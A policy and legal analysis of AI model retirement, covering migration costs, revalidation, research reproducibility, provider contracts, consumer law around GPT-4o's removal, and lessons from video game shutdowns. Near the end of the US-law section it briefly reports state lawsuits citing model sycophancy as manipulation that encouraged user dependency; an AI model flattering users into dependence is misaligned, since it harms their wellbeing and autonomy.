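*When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (Casey, Roberts and colleagues, 2026), a detailed account from the customer-service software company Verint, describes how the company replaced Claude 3 Haiku in a system that mainly helps call-centre staff answer questions. The system handles 5.3 million chats a month in six regions.

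Eleven models passed Verint's checks on privacy, bias, licensing and cost. The company dropped two that could not reliably produce answers in the structured format its software needed, and three that were not clearly more accurate than the old model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was more accurate but too slow, with typical response times of 1.7 to 1.9 seconds, compared with 1.1 to 1.2 for the old model. Claude 4.5 Haiku was the most accurate, but it cost more and was missing from three of the four non-US regions that Verint compared. Verint chose Qwen3-32B for most uses and Amazon's Nova 2 Lite for file processing.

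Verint has over a dozen products that use language models and has had to replace models roughly every 12 months. To learn how far it could trust its automated scoring, it had three people grade 146 answers together by hand. In this case, the new models were cheaper and faster, and answered at least as well. Retirement can push a company into an improvement it had been putting off, so the cost of migrating is not entirely a loss. But Verint had to test the new models to find this out, and a smaller company might be unable to test as much.

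### Revalidation in hospitals and banks

Where mistakes are dangerous, users need to repeat the checks they made on the old model before adopting a new one. *Practical Guide to Large Language Models for Information Extraction in Behavioral Health* describes minimum checks for hospitals that use a model to find information in patients' notes, such as signs of self-harm. The hospital collects at least 100 of its own notes, with identifying details removed. Two qualified clinicians label them independently, and their agreement should reach 0.70 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The hospital also sets its pass mark in advance, for example that the model must find at least 85% of safety-critical cases. The guide treats even a changed prompt as a significant update to the system, and replacing the model is surely a bigger change.

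Advice for other parts of a hospital is similar. *From Algorithm Performance to Laboratory Deployment*, a review of AI in clinical chemistry, says laboratories should record the exact version they validated and reassess performance after any substantive update. *Benchmarking Open-Source Large Language Models for Breast Ultrasound Report Processing* found that newer groups of models generally scored higher, but scores within the same release period varied too much for a model's release date to be a reliable guide to its performance. It suggests that hospitals freeze the version they use and test again before upgrading. A hospital that uses a hosted model can freeze the version only until the provider retires it.

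The closest official standard for American banks is the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other regulators. The guidance covers models that produce quantitative estimates and says validation generally comes before first use, including for vendor products. Validation means checking the model's design and limits, comparing its outputs with real outcomes, and continuing to monitor it. An urgent business need can justify using a model before validation is complete, with tighter limits or closer monitoring.

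However, the guidance does not apply to generative AI and leaves each bank to decide what controls such systems need. It is not binding even for the models it covers. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the regulator of national banks, confirms both points and says that the regulators plan to ask for information about banks' use of AI. A bank that voluntarily followed the guidance for a language model would have to validate the replacement before the shutdown or rely on the exception for urgent need. A short notice period makes it more likely that the bank would need the exception.

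Providers and cloud companies leave this work to the customer. In a Microsoft blog post, *A practical, enterprise‑grade approach to model upgrades*, Nagvekar (2026) advises customers to evaluate, migrate and validate their applications before the retirement deadline. They cannot start until the replacement is available, which left a hospital using Claude Sonnet 4.5 about nine weeks for all of this. The published advice covers what to check but not how long it takes, so it is hard to derive a suitable notice period from it.

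### Experiments that nobody can repeat

For a researcher, even a thoroughly tested replacement is a different object of study. The problem drew wide attention in March 2023, when OpenAI gave three days' notice that it would end support for Codex, a model for writing code. AI Snake Oil's *OpenAI’s policies hinder reproducible research on language models* counted 96 papers that mentioned Codex in their abstracts. After criticism, OpenAI let researchers apply to keep using the model, but only for a limited, unspecified period.

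The article also explained why a newer model is a poor substitute. If a second team uses it and gets a different result, nobody can tell whether the original paper was wrong or the change of model caused the difference.

Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues later ran into this difficulty in *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering* (2025). They tried to repeat 18 studies from two leading 2024 conferences that had used OpenAI's models and appeared to have published their code and data. The team could run only five of the studies and could not fully reproduce any of them. One had run most of its experiments on `code-davinci-002`, a Codex model, and the team could not repeat that part. Another had reported that models translated Python programs into other languages correctly 79.9% of the time. The team's repeated runs gave between 46% and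 55%, but the reason for the gap is unclear because the original paper did not specify which version of GPT-4 was used.

Retired models hindered the work on five of the 18 studies, while missing files and incompatible software libraries each affected six. Of the 85 papers the team first considered, 50 had no usable published code and data. Most of this research would have been impossible to repeat exactly even with permanent access to every model.

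Retirement is nonetheless a growing part of the problem. *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress* (Dong, Locatelli and colleagues, 2026) examined 74,029 papers on language technology. Of the 20,575 that used a closed model from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, 34% had used at least one that had been shut down by June 2026. For 1,348 papers, every such model they used had been shut down. These figures are already out of date, because OpenAI had scheduled GPT-4, one of the two closed models that appeared in the most papers, for shutdown in October 2026. The other, GPT-4o, is soon to follow.

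Model retirement also affects medical research. Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues (2026), in *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications*, collected 8,931 mentions of specific models in the abstracts of biomedical papers. In 42% of them, the model had already been retired when the paper came out or was due to be within two years. Only 3% involved a model that had already been retired, but the share was much higher for some short-lived models. For example, a third of the papers that used Claude 3.5 Sonnet appeared after Anthropic had retired it. Peer review can take up much of the time a model is available, so when a reviewer asks for one more experiment, researchers may no longer be able to run it.

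It is harder to say how much knowledge is lost as a result. Other teams never try to repeat most experiments, and a claim about language models in general should hold for other models too. Dong and colleagues measured only whether researchers could run the original experiment again, not whether its conclusions could still be tested. The loss is most serious when a claim is about one model, such as how often it gave unsafe medical advice.

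Researchers can limit the damage themselves. Dong and colleagues found that only 14% of mentions of closed models gave an exact snapshot. Without one, a later team would not know which model to use, even if it were still running. Dong and colleagues recommend that each paper name the version and either publish the model's raw outputs, include a comparison with an open-weight model, or acknowledge that exact repetition will be impossible.

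Longer notice would help a team finish its experiments and save the outputs, but a reader who doubts the result three years later would still need the model itself or an archived copy. Saved outputs are a partial substitute. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) re-examined a study that named 15 models and found that ten were no longer available within about three months of the original tests. Because the raw outputs survived, other researchers can still check the analysis, but they cannot give new prompts to the ten missing models.

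## What does the law already require of providers?

None of the main consumer or technology laws in the European Union, China or the United States specifies how long a provider must keep an AI model in service. Some give users a right to notice, or a right to cancel and get a partial refund. A European remedy for consumers whose service was changed improperly comes closest to providing continued access, but nobody appears to have tried using it for an AI model.

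### What the contracts promise

OpenAI has different contracts for consumers in Europe, consumers elsewhere and businesses. Its *Europe Terms of Use*, which also cover Switzerland and the UK, require it to give at least 30 days' notice of changes to the services or terms that "materially adversely impact you". However, OpenAI does not promise to offer its services "forever or in their current form".

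Consumers elsewhere get less protection. In OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), in force since 1 January, the 30 days apply only to changes "to these Terms". OpenAI also promises advance notice and a refund of unused prepayments if it discontinues "our Services". That promise would cover closing ChatGPT, but probably not removing one model from its menu.

An American user therefore had no clear contractual right to any notice when OpenAI gave 15 days' notice in January 2026 that it would remove GPT-4o. A French user may have had a right to 30 days' notice, if the European terms already had their present wording and losing GPT-4o was a "material" harm to that user.

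In the *Business Terms* that govern its API, OpenAI guarantees that its services will "conform in all material respects with the documentation". In its developer documentation, it promises six months' notice before retiring a generally available model, so a customer who got only three months' notice for GPT-4o could argue that OpenAI broke the contract. OpenAI could reply that the guarantee covers only how a service works while it runs, and that it is free to revise its documentation. The argument also depends on which version of the terms a customer has. The wording quoted here comes from a version that still mentions ChatGPT Team, a plan OpenAI has since renamed.

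Even a customer who won might not recover much:

| Contract | Standard of service | OpenAI's liability | Disputes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumers in Europe | Reasonable skill and care | Losses that it caused by breach or could have foreseen | Local courts |
| Consumers elsewhere | "As is" | Up to 12 months' fees or $100, whichever is more | Individual arbitration or small claims court |
| Businesses and API | Matches the documentation | Usually up to 12 months' fees, excluding lost profits | Individual arbitration or small claims court |

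An American who pays $20 a month for ChatGPT Plus could recover at most $240 from OpenAI, a year's fees. A software company whose product failed could also recover no more than it had paid OpenAI in the past year, however many sales it lost. OpenAI's contracts with both customers also bar class actions, the usual way to pursue many small claims together.

Few users will know any of this. Shaaban, Luccioni and Birhane (2026) analysed the terms of six generative AI services from an EU consumer's point of view and note that such terms are legally binding but poorly understood.

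### GPT-4o under EU consumer law

EU consumers have rights that a contract cannot remove. Article 19 of the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/770* (2019), known as the Digital Content Directive, covers changes to a digital service that a company supplies over a period of time. The company may make a change that it does not need to keep the service up to standard, but only on these conditions:

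- The contract "allows, and provides a valid reason for," the change.
- The change costs the consumer nothing extra.
- The company informs the consumer clearly.
- If the change does more than minor harm to the consumer's access or use, the company gives notice "reasonably in advance on a durable medium". The notice has to describe the change, say when it will happen, and explain the consumer's right to cancel or to keep the old version.

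If the harm is more than minor, the consumer can cancel free of charge within 30 days. The consumer does not have this right if the company lets them keep the unmodified service at no extra cost and that service still meets the required standard.

The Directive applies to a ChatGPT Plus subscriber in Germany who lost GPT-4o on 13 February 2026 only if she is a consumer. Someone who subscribed for work would normally fall outside it, and member states decide how to treat people who use a service for both work and private life. Professionals who lost a workflow built on GPT-4o may therefore have less protection than people who used it for companionship.

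Removing GPT-4o was probably a "modification", because her ChatGPT subscription continued with one fewer option. A court could instead treat GPT-4o as a separate service that had ended, and then Article 19 would not apply. That reading seems less natural, because OpenAI never sold GPT-4o to consumers on its own.

It is unclear whether the contract gave a valid reason. OpenAI's European terms list examples of why it may change its services, including safety, new technology and "changes we make in the usual course of developing our Services". The last is close to circular, because it would justify almost any change OpenAI made. Valid reasons under the Directive can include important operational needs, and OpenAI's wish to concentrate on its most popular models might qualify. It is harder to say whether the contract stated that reason clearly enough.

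**Cost.** OpenAI met this condition, because the subscriber could use the newer models without paying more.

OpenAI looks most legally exposed on notice. The Directive sets no number of days, so a court would have to decide whether 15 days was reasonable. The 30 days in OpenAI's own European terms would be an obvious comparison.

The notice must also be in a durable medium, meaning one that lets the consumer store the information, such as an email. In *Content Services v Bundesarbeitskammer* (2012), decided under an earlier consumer law, the EU's Court of Justice held that a link to an ordinary web page was not enough. OpenAI published its decision on its website, and the #Keep4o Community (2026), a campaign group, says there was "no direct communication to users". Any emails OpenAI did send would also have had to explain the right to cancel, which the web announcement did not mention.

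All of this matters only if losing GPT-4o did more than minor harm to the subscriber's use of ChatGPT. The test is objective and depends on the service's purpose and the features people normally expect from such a service. OpenAI could argue that ChatGPT still answered questions and wrote text, and did both better than before. The subscriber could reply that she paid partly for a choice of models. Her attachment to GPT-4o would probably count for little, because OpenAI sold ChatGPT as a general assistant. A user of a dedicated companion app would have a better argument, because the companion's personality is a main feature of that service.

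If the harm was more than minor, she could cancel until 15 March or until 30 days after she received the required information, whichever was later. OpenAI would have to refund the unused part of her subscription. She could already cancel a monthly plan at any time, so Article 19 adds only a refund for the rest of the month. A user who wanted GPT-4o back would not get it by cancelling, and would lose access to the replacement too.

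The first removal, in August 2025, was a clearer breach. Willison quotes release notes from the day of the launch that listed eight models for retirement, and same-day notice is not "in advance". Within days OpenAI gave paying users GPT-4o again at no extra cost, which is roughly what Article 19 allows as an alternative to cancellation. But from September it sent some of their conversations to other models, so it is doubtful that they had the unmodified service. The Directive can cover free users too, because it applies to many services provided in exchange for personal data, but the right to cancel a free account helps users even less.

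#### Could a user demand the model back?

A consumer might be able to get more than a refund if OpenAI broke the conditions in Article 19. She would argue that her contract promised GPT-4o, so ChatGPT without it no longer conformed. OpenAI would have to prove that the service did conform. If OpenAI could not, she could ask it to fix the service, unless that was impossible or disproportionately expensive.

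OpenAI could hardly have claimed in February 2026 that providing GPT-4o was impossible, because it was still serving GPT-4o snapshots through the API. It could argue that the cost was too high, or that Plus promised a selection of models rather than any particular one. The second argument seems strong unless OpenAI had named GPT-4o when the user subscribed. Even if the user won, the remedy would only correct a badly handled retirement. OpenAI could probably still retire the model later by giving proper notice and a valid reason.

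She may also be able to claim compensation, depending on where she lives. According to ECC Finland's *Digital content and services*, the Directive leaves compensation to national law.

#### Unfair terms

Under the EU's Unfair Contract Terms Directive of 1993, a standard term in a consumer contract is unfair if, contrary to good faith, it creates a "significant imbalance" between the parties that harms the consumer. An unfair term does not bind the consumer. Terms that may be unfair include those that let a company alter a service without a valid reason or end an open-ended contract without reasonable notice.

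If a court struck out OpenAI's "usual course of developing our Services" clause, OpenAI might have no contractual permission to remove GPT-4o for the reasons it gave. It would then have failed the first condition of Article 19, even with a year's notice. Consumer organisations can bring such cases, so a challenge would not have to depend on one subscriber suing over a few euros. A provider could respond by writing more specific reasons into its contract, which would tell users more but would not require it to keep any model running.

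### What EU businesses can rely on

These consumer rules do not help a company that uses the API. The Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, helps customers switch between "data processing services", which are mainly cloud services. The term probably includes hosted models, because its definition covers on-demand access to shared computing resources.

A provider can require no more than two months' notice from a customer who wants to leave. It then has to help the customer move, normally within 30 days, and keep the contracted service running in the meantime. The customer can take its data, but not the provider's trade secrets or intellectual property. A company leaving OpenAI could therefore take its prompts, the model's outputs and the examples it had used for fine-tuning. It could not take GPT-4o's weights, and probably not the weights of its own fine-tuned version.

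These duties begin when a customer decides to switch, not when a provider decides to retire a model. They also address the wrong problem for most developers, because a right to move data does not reduce the work of testing a replacement.

Banks and other financial firms have stronger protection under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025. If a technology supplier supports a critical or important function, the firm must have an exit plan that allows for the supplier failing or its service getting worse. The contract must also provide an "adequate transition period", in which the supplier continues the service while the firm moves to another supplier or brings the work in-house.

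Under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), the service that must continue during a transition is the one the contract describes. If the contract promises access to OpenAI's API, OpenAI can keep that promise while replacing the models behind it. A bank could negotiate a contract that guarantees a specific model snapshot during the transition. DORA gives the bank a good reason to ask for this, but it neither obliges the provider to agree nor sets a minimum length for the transition.

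The EU's AI Act adds almost no requirements on retirement. Providers of general-purpose models must give companies that build on them certain information, including the model's release date but not a retirement date. Under the voluntary code of practice that accompanies the Act, signatories keep a model's documentation for ten years after its release and protect the weights of their most capable models until they publish or securely delete them. They can therefore delete a model within those ten years but must still keep its documentation. The Act also lets the European Commission ask a provider to withdraw a general-purpose model, so any EU duty to keep models available would need an exception for such requests.

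### China's rule for companion services

China's Interim Measures on human-like AI services come closest to addressing retirement directly. They apply to products that imitate a person's character and style of communication to provide continuing emotional interaction. They took effect on 15 July 2026 (Duball, *China's regulation on AI companions takes force*). Article 20 requires a provider that stops offering such a service to tell users beforehand or, if it cannot, to promptly publish an announcement (Japanese translation in City-Yuwa, *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法*, 2026).

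Article 20 does not specify how many days' notice is enough or what makes advance notice impossible. A provider could perhaps comply by telling users the night before. Still, the rule would clearly apply to a closure like that of the companion app Soulmate and would have required some warning.

Article 20 probably does not apply when a provider replaces the model inside a service that continues. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes Article 20 as covering a provider that ceases a service "entirely". Two other articles of the Measures support this reading. Article 10 lists upgrades and termination as separate stages in a service's life. Article 22 requires a provider to complete a new safety assessment and send it to the regulator when new technology causes a major change in the service. A provider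 that replaced its model might therefore have to report to the regulator without having to warn its users.

The rule's present wording gives users little basis for insisting that a service has ended when a companion loses its personality but the app still opens. There is a case for reading the rule more broadly, because those users may feel that the service has ended, and the regulator could issue guidance to that effect.

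Even on the broadest reading, the Measures would probably not have covered GPT-4o. Latham & Watkins thinks the Measures are unlikely to apply to providers outside China. They also exclude work assistants and question-answering services that do not involve continuing emotional interaction, so it is debatable whether they would cover a general product like ChatGPT.

The penalties are small for a large company. Authorities normally start with a warning and an order to correct the problem. If the provider refuses or the case is serious, they can fine it 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (about $1,500 to $15,000) and order it to stop the service, though that order does little to punish a provider for closing a service without warning.

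Other parts of the Measures would make it harder to require continued access. Providers must not flatter users to the point of causing emotional dependence, and must restrict or suspend a service that turns out to pose a major safety risk. However, users have a right to copy their chat history, so they could keep a record of a companion that the provider is about to withdraw.

### American laws on AI

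Several US states now regulate companion chatbots, but mainly to protect people while they are using them. California's SB 243 defines a companion chatbot partly by its ability to "sustain a relationship across multiple interactions". Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* explains that under this law, operators must disclose that the chatbot is an AI where users might think otherwise, and maintain procedures for conversations about suicide and self-harm. People injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000. New York's law has similar rules on disclosure and self-harm. The Forum's account of both laws and the other main chatbot bills of 2025 mentions no duty to warn users before withdrawing a companion.

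*Regulating Artificial Intimacy* (Fraser, Szczuka and Ciriello, 2026) compares these laws with Australia's online safety code and argues that all of them focus too narrowly on particular harms. It proposes a general duty of care for providers of AI companions, to limit the power that companies gain over users' emotional lives. Such a duty could plausibly cover how a company ends a user's relationship with a chatbot, without a separate rule for each kind of ending. But it would leave providers unsure how much notice was enough until a regulator or court told them.

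The laws on the most advanced ("frontier") models are less relevant to retirement. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, report serious incidents and publish information when they release a new frontier model. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, which take effect in January 2027, also centre on safety frameworks and incidents. A provider may have to publish information when it launches a replacement model, but none of these duties involves telling users that the old one is being retired.

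### Could a retirement be deceptive or unfair?

That leaves American users mostly with general consumer law. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against "unfair or deceptive" business practices, and states have similar laws. *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*, from the privacy group EPIC, says that "No law has an AI exemption".

A company deceives consumers if its claims or omissions are likely to mislead reasonable people about something that matters to their decisions. In GPT-4o's case, the best evidence of deception is the promise of "plenty of notice" that Sam Altman made after the model was first removed. According to the #keep4o movement's *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026), he said in October that OpenAI had "no plans to sunset 4o", and thousands of users renewed their subscriptions because of these assurances. OpenAI announced the retirement three months later.

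"No plans" can be true in October even if the company changes its mind by January, so a regulator would need internal documents showing that OpenAI already intended to retire the model. "Plenty of notice" is a better basis for a claim, because OpenAI controlled whether it kept the promise, but the phrase is vague. A promise of 60 days' notice, like Anthropic's, would be much easier to enforce.

The FTC can find a practice unfair even if the provider made no false statement. It has to show that the practice causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid, and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh the injury. Users could not avoid losing GPT-4o, since they had no copy. But retiring old models has a real benefit, because it frees money and computers for better models. And the best-documented effect of the retirement was emotional harm, which does not ordinarily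 make a practice unfair under the FTC's 1980 policy statement on unfairness.

The FTC could more easily make a case against retiring a model without notice than against retiring it at all. A few weeks' warning would have been little burden to OpenAI in August 2025, so it is hard to see what benefit to consumers justified giving none. Even so, the FTC would need to show substantial financial or practical harm, which is harder because OpenAI restored the model for paying users within days.

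FedScoop's *Consumer complaints to FTC on AI tools* describes about 200 complaints against AI companies in an FTC database. Several in the released file, FedScoop's *Responsive Complaints* (2025), are about GPT-4o's first removal. One ChatGPT Plus subscriber said they could no longer reproduce or continue part of a research project, and asked for 12 more months of access or an affordable "Legacy Access" option. Another person accused OpenAI of a "bait-and-switch" for moving a free model behind a subscription. A free user outside the United States reported severe physical symptoms after the removal and asked for a standard notice policy with a transition of at least 12 months.

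These accounts are unverified, and the FTC does not have to act on a complaint. There is no sign that it investigated, either in response to these complaints or after the #keep4o movement asked it and a Senate committee to investigate the second removal.

Campaigners have also tried disability law. The #Keep4o Community's case file of May 2026, prepared for the justice departments of California and Delaware, draws on a survey of 645 people. It argues that retiring GPT-4o had an unlawful "disparate impact" on disabled users, many of whom said they relied on the model as an accessibility aid. The survey came from the campaign, so it cannot show how the retirement affected disabled users in general. The legal argument is also difficult, because American courts disagree about how far the Americans with Disabilities Act applies to online services, and its regulations do not generally require a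 business to stock special goods for disabled customers. The campaigners said OpenAI had not replied.

Nobody appears to have sued over the removal of a model. OpenAI faces many lawsuits about other things. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes 13 filed on 13 and 14 October 2026, eight of them by state attorneys general. The states mainly accuse OpenAI of calling its products safe when they were harmful, and of collecting children's data without proper consent. They also cite the sycophancy of some of its models as evidence that it manipulated users and encouraged dependency. If those claims succeed, providers will have a reason to withdraw such models sooner. A court is also unlikely to order a company to restore a model while the company is being sued over that model's effects on users.

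## What do the rules for abandoned video games and software show?

Long before AI companies began retiring models, publishers of online video games were shutting down games that people had paid for. Players have campaigned for a legal remedy in the United States and Europe. In the US they have won permission to repair some games themselves, but neither the US nor the EU has a general requirement that publishers keep a game working.

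### "Abandonware" is still under copyright

"Abandonware" is an informal name for software, often an old game, that its owner no longer sells or supports. Fans collect these programs and share them online for free. Despite the name, copyright, unlike a trademark, isn't lost through disuse. For a program written by a US company's employees, it normally lasts 95 years from publication. Someone who shares an abandoned game without permission is therefore usually breaking the law, and goes unpunished because the owner doesn't notice, doesn't care or no longer exists.

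Like the owner of abandoned software, a provider that retires a model stops offering it but keeps the rights. Abandonware survives because many people have copies. Users of a hosted model have none, so the provider would not help them by not enforcing its rights.

### Permission to break a digital lock

A player who has a copy of a game may not be free to repair it. Section 1201 of the US copyright statute, which Congress added in 1998 through the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, bans breaking the technical locks that control access to copyrighted works. Suppose a game contacts the publisher's server each time it starts, to check that the copy is genuine. Once the publisher closes the server, the game won't start, and a player who removes the check may be breaking the law.

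Congress allowed exemptions from the ban. Every three years the head of the Copyright Office considers petitions from the public and recommends exemptions to the Librarian of Congress, who can adopt them by regulation. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026), the test is whether the ban harms, or is likely to harm in the next three years, people's ability to use a type of work without infringing copyright. An exemption lapses after three years unless the Librarian renews it.

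The Librarian of Congress first granted an exemption for games with closed servers in 2015. It let players bypass an authentication check that no longer worked so they could play on their own machines, and let libraries, archives and museums do the same to preserve a game. It did not cover games that kept some of their content on the publisher's server. A museum in California then asked the Copyright Office to add multiplayer online games (IPWatchdog, *Video Game Companies Seek DMCA Exemption for Online Video Game Preservation*, 2018). The 2018 rules partly granted this request, letting an institution restore such a game if it had lawfully obtained both the server's code and the player's version. Publishers rarely hand over server code, so institutions can seldom use this permission without their help.

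In 2024 the Copyright Office refused to go further by letting libraries and archives share out-of-print games remotely, as the Software Preservation Network had requested. The Video Game History Foundation supported the petition, and its *Statement on the DMCA 2024 triennial review ruling* (2024) explains that the aim was to reach researchers who could not visit in person. The Entertainment Software Association, the games industry's main American lobby group, argued that remote access could become a free "online arcade" and hurt sales of re-released classics. infoDOCKET's *U.S. Copyright Office Rejects DMCA Exemption to Support Game Preservation* (2024) quotes a report that the Office sided with the association. According to Insider Gaming, one reason was that the petitioners had not proposed a clear requirement to find out who the users were or why they wanted a game.

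An archive of retired AI models would face the same objection, because researchers would almost certainly use it remotely and providers could say that it competed with their current models. The archive would have a stronger case if it checked who its users were and what they wanted to study. OpenAI did something like this in 2023, when it let researchers apply to keep using Codex.

The next set of exemptions will take effect in October 2027. On 28 October 2026 the U.S. Copyright Office announced that it intends to recommend renewing every current exemption except the one for repairing medical devices, which it will examine afresh. The Office's *Petitions to Renew Prior Exemptions* lists the exemption for games with closed servers, so that exemption will probably continue until October 2030. The Office has sorted the requests for new or wider exemptions into ten groups and will take comments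 on them until 22 March 2027.

### What an exemption could do for a model's users

An exemption protects people who repair something they already have. It does not require the publisher to supply a missing part, and it does not legalise selling or sharing tools for breaking the lock. How much it helps therefore depends on how much of the product is in the user's hands:

| Product | What the user has | What the shutdown removes | What an exemption can do |
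|---|---|---|---|
| Single-player game with an online check | The whole game | The check | Let the player bypass the check |
| Multiplayer online game | The part that runs on the player's machine | The server software | Let a museum restore the game if it has the server code |
| Downloaded AI model with an online licence check | Locked weights and software | The check | Let the user bypass the check, if the Librarian adopted such an exemption |
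| Hosted AI model | Prompts, outputs and chat history | The model | Nothing |

Hardly anyone who lost GPT-4o or Claude Sonnet 4.5 could have used an exemption. Users had no lock to break on their own computers, and breaking into the provider's computers would be a crime under other laws. Open weights usually don't need an exemption, because they come without a lock.

In its 2024 rulemaking, the Copyright Office considered a request to exempt research into the trustworthiness of AI systems, such as tests for bias, from section 1201's ban on breaking digital locks. IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024) reported that the Office refused because the researchers' difficulties did not arise from section 1201. A provider can stop unwelcome research on a hosted model by closing the researcher's account, and an exemption from the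 ban would not reopen it.

### From The Crew to 1.3 million signatures

European campaigners asked for a duty on publishers, which the American exemptions do not impose. Their campaign, Stop Killing Games, began after Ubisoft shut down The Crew, an online racing game, in spring 2024 and left everyone who had bought it unable to play. The organisers then started a European Citizens' Initiative, a formal petition to which the European Commission must reply if it gets a million signatures and meets minimum numbers in a quarter of the member states.

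Their initiative, "Stop Destroying Videogames", collected signatures for a year from 31 July 2024. It received 1,294,188 verified signatures and met the national minimum in 24 of the 27 member states, according to Politis' *European Commission to Examine Citizens’ Initiative on Video Games Preservation*.

The organisers demanded less than the slogan suggested. Publishers could still stop supporting a game, but they would have to leave it in a playable state. They would keep their intellectual property, and the organisers did not ask them to spend anything on the game after support ended. The organisers told the Commission and the European Parliament that they wanted the duty to apply only to future games, which developers could design from the start to keep working after their servers shut down.

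On 16 June 2026, the European Commission rejected a legal duty to keep games playable, concluding in its *Communication from the Commission on the European Citizens’ Initiative* (2026) that such a duty "would not be proportionate". Its main reason is intellectual property. Copyright owners may decide how long a licence lasts, and a duty to hand over server software could expose trade secrets. Games also contain other companies' property, such as the real cars in a racing game, under licences that may have expired.

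The Commission also pointed to the cost of engineering, testing and renewing licences, in an industry where 26% of European developers had been laid off within 12 months. It worried that unmaintained games could expose players to security risks, and that publishers could suffer for what happened on badly run private servers. Finally, it said consumer law already protects players' money.

Consumer groups told the Commission that some single-player games go online only to check who the player is, so publishers could easily keep them working. The concerns about trade secrets and server software hardly apply to such games, and the Commission does not explain why a duty limited to them would be disproportionate. Its case against a duty is much stronger for large multiplayer games, which may depend on other companies' software for matching players or catching cheats.

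The point about consumer law also doesn't address what players were asking for. The European Consumer Organisation told the Commission that players mainly want to keep the games they bought rather than get money back. Similarly, far more of the #keep4o protesters' posts asked for access to GPT-4o than for compensation.

### What the Commission offered instead

The Commission promised to start talks with the industry and consumer groups by the end of 2026 about a voluntary code of conduct on how to close a game. The code could cover clearer labels in online shops and cooperation with museums and archives. By the same date, it also plans to publish a report on the Digital Content Directive. The report will cover the closure of digital services in general, so it may also matter for AI models.

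EGDF, the federation of European game developers, welcomed the idea of a code, provided it suits small companies. The law firm Lewis Silkin thinks even a voluntary code could become the standard by which regulators and courts judge publishers. That is plausible only if the code contains specific terms, such as a number of days' notice.

The campaign's founder said that the Commission "is no longer the deciding factor" (Bailey, 2026, *EU rules against Stop Killing Games*). Supporters are now looking to the European Parliament. The European Pirate Party's *European Commission Rejects Legislative Action on “Stop Destroying Videogames” Initiative* (2026) calls for stronger protection than a voluntary code and suggests that the Digital Fairness Act, a planned EU consumer law, could provide it. The UK government has also declined to change its consumer law, and the UK Parliament debated a petition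 on the subject in November 2025.

A French court may settle part of the dispute sooner. The consumer group UFC-Que Choisir sued Ubisoft over The Crew in March 2026. It wants the court in Créteil to decide whether buying a game gives the player an independent right to use it (Schröter, *‘Stop Destroying Videogames’, an EU Citizens’ Initiative to protect video games*, 2026). Ubisoft says players bought limited access, not full ownership (Aaj News, *EU rules out mandate to keep video games playable, seeks voluntary code*, 2026). A ruling for the players would help AI users only if they had also bought something, which a chatbot subscriber would struggle to show.

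The most useful part of the reply for AI users is probably about informing customers. The European Commission says that the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive requires a publisher that has decided to close a game to tell consumers, because the news could affect whether they spend more money in it. By the same logic, a provider that has decided to retire a model should tell subscribers before they renew to keep using that model.

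The rule does not set a number of days' notice, but it would stop a provider from withholding a decision to retire a model while it collected renewals. The rule depends on what matters to the average consumer, so OpenAI could argue that the average ChatGPT subscriber did not care about GPT-4o. The Commission's reading also does not bind the courts.

### California's Protect Our Games Act

California came closer to passing a law on shutdowns. A 2024 state law already requires sellers to tell customers when "buying" a digital product only gets them a licence. In February 2026 Assembly Member Chris Ward introduced AB 1921, the Protect Our Games Act, which would have covered shutdowns. GovBuddy's *AB 1921* (2026) reproduces the text as amended on 23 June.

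The bill covered games first sold or re-released from 2028. A company would have had to warn players 60 days before ending a service that a game needed for ordinary use. The warning had to appear in the game and on the company's website, and had to include:

- the shutdown date
- the services and features that players would lose
- any known security risks
- how to keep playing or get a refund.

From the shutdown date, the company would have had to do at least one of three things: supply a version or update that worked without its servers, give players the server software or instructions for running their own server, or refund them. Some companies already do the first voluntarily. Players who logged in to MultiVersus during its last few months in 2025 received an update that let them keep playing offline, according to Engadget's *California bill to preserve online games fails committee vote*.

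The bill would not have forced any company to keep a game playable, because a company could have complied by giving refunds instead. The June amendments also changed the refund from the price the player had paid to the highest price the company had charged in the past 12 months. A company planning a shutdown could therefore have reduced its refunds by cutting the game's price a year ahead.

The Assembly passed the bill by 43 votes to 16. On 29 June it failed in a Senate committee, where it needed a majority of the 11 members but got four votes in favour, three against and four abstentions. The committee agreed to let the bill come back, but it appears to have died when the session ended. LegiScan's *CA AB1921* (2026) shows no further action, and the legislature finished its session around the start of September, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *California lawmakers conclude the legislative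 session. Here’s what they passed* (2026). A campaign volunteer quoted by Engadget said supporters would try again in California, introduce versions in other states and consider a federal bill.

Even if it had passed and applied to all software, the bill would have done little for people who use AI models. It exempted free games and subscriptions that give access only while the customer keeps paying. ChatGPT's consumer plans are either free or subscriptions of this kind. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit warns in *Sending Games to a Farm Upstate* that such exceptions would push game companies towards the exempt business models, which AI companies already use.

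### How far the comparison holds

The players' strongest argument is that a publisher took away something they had bought. A person who pays $20 a month for a chatbot has not bought a model, and gets the service they paid for until the model is retired. Fine-tuned models are an exception, because a customer who pays OpenAI to fine-tune GPT-4o has paid up front for something it expects to keep using, much as a player buys an item inside an online game. The Commission says that players may be owed a partial refund for such items when a game closes early. But most customers who fine-tune models are businesses, which EU consumer law does not protect.

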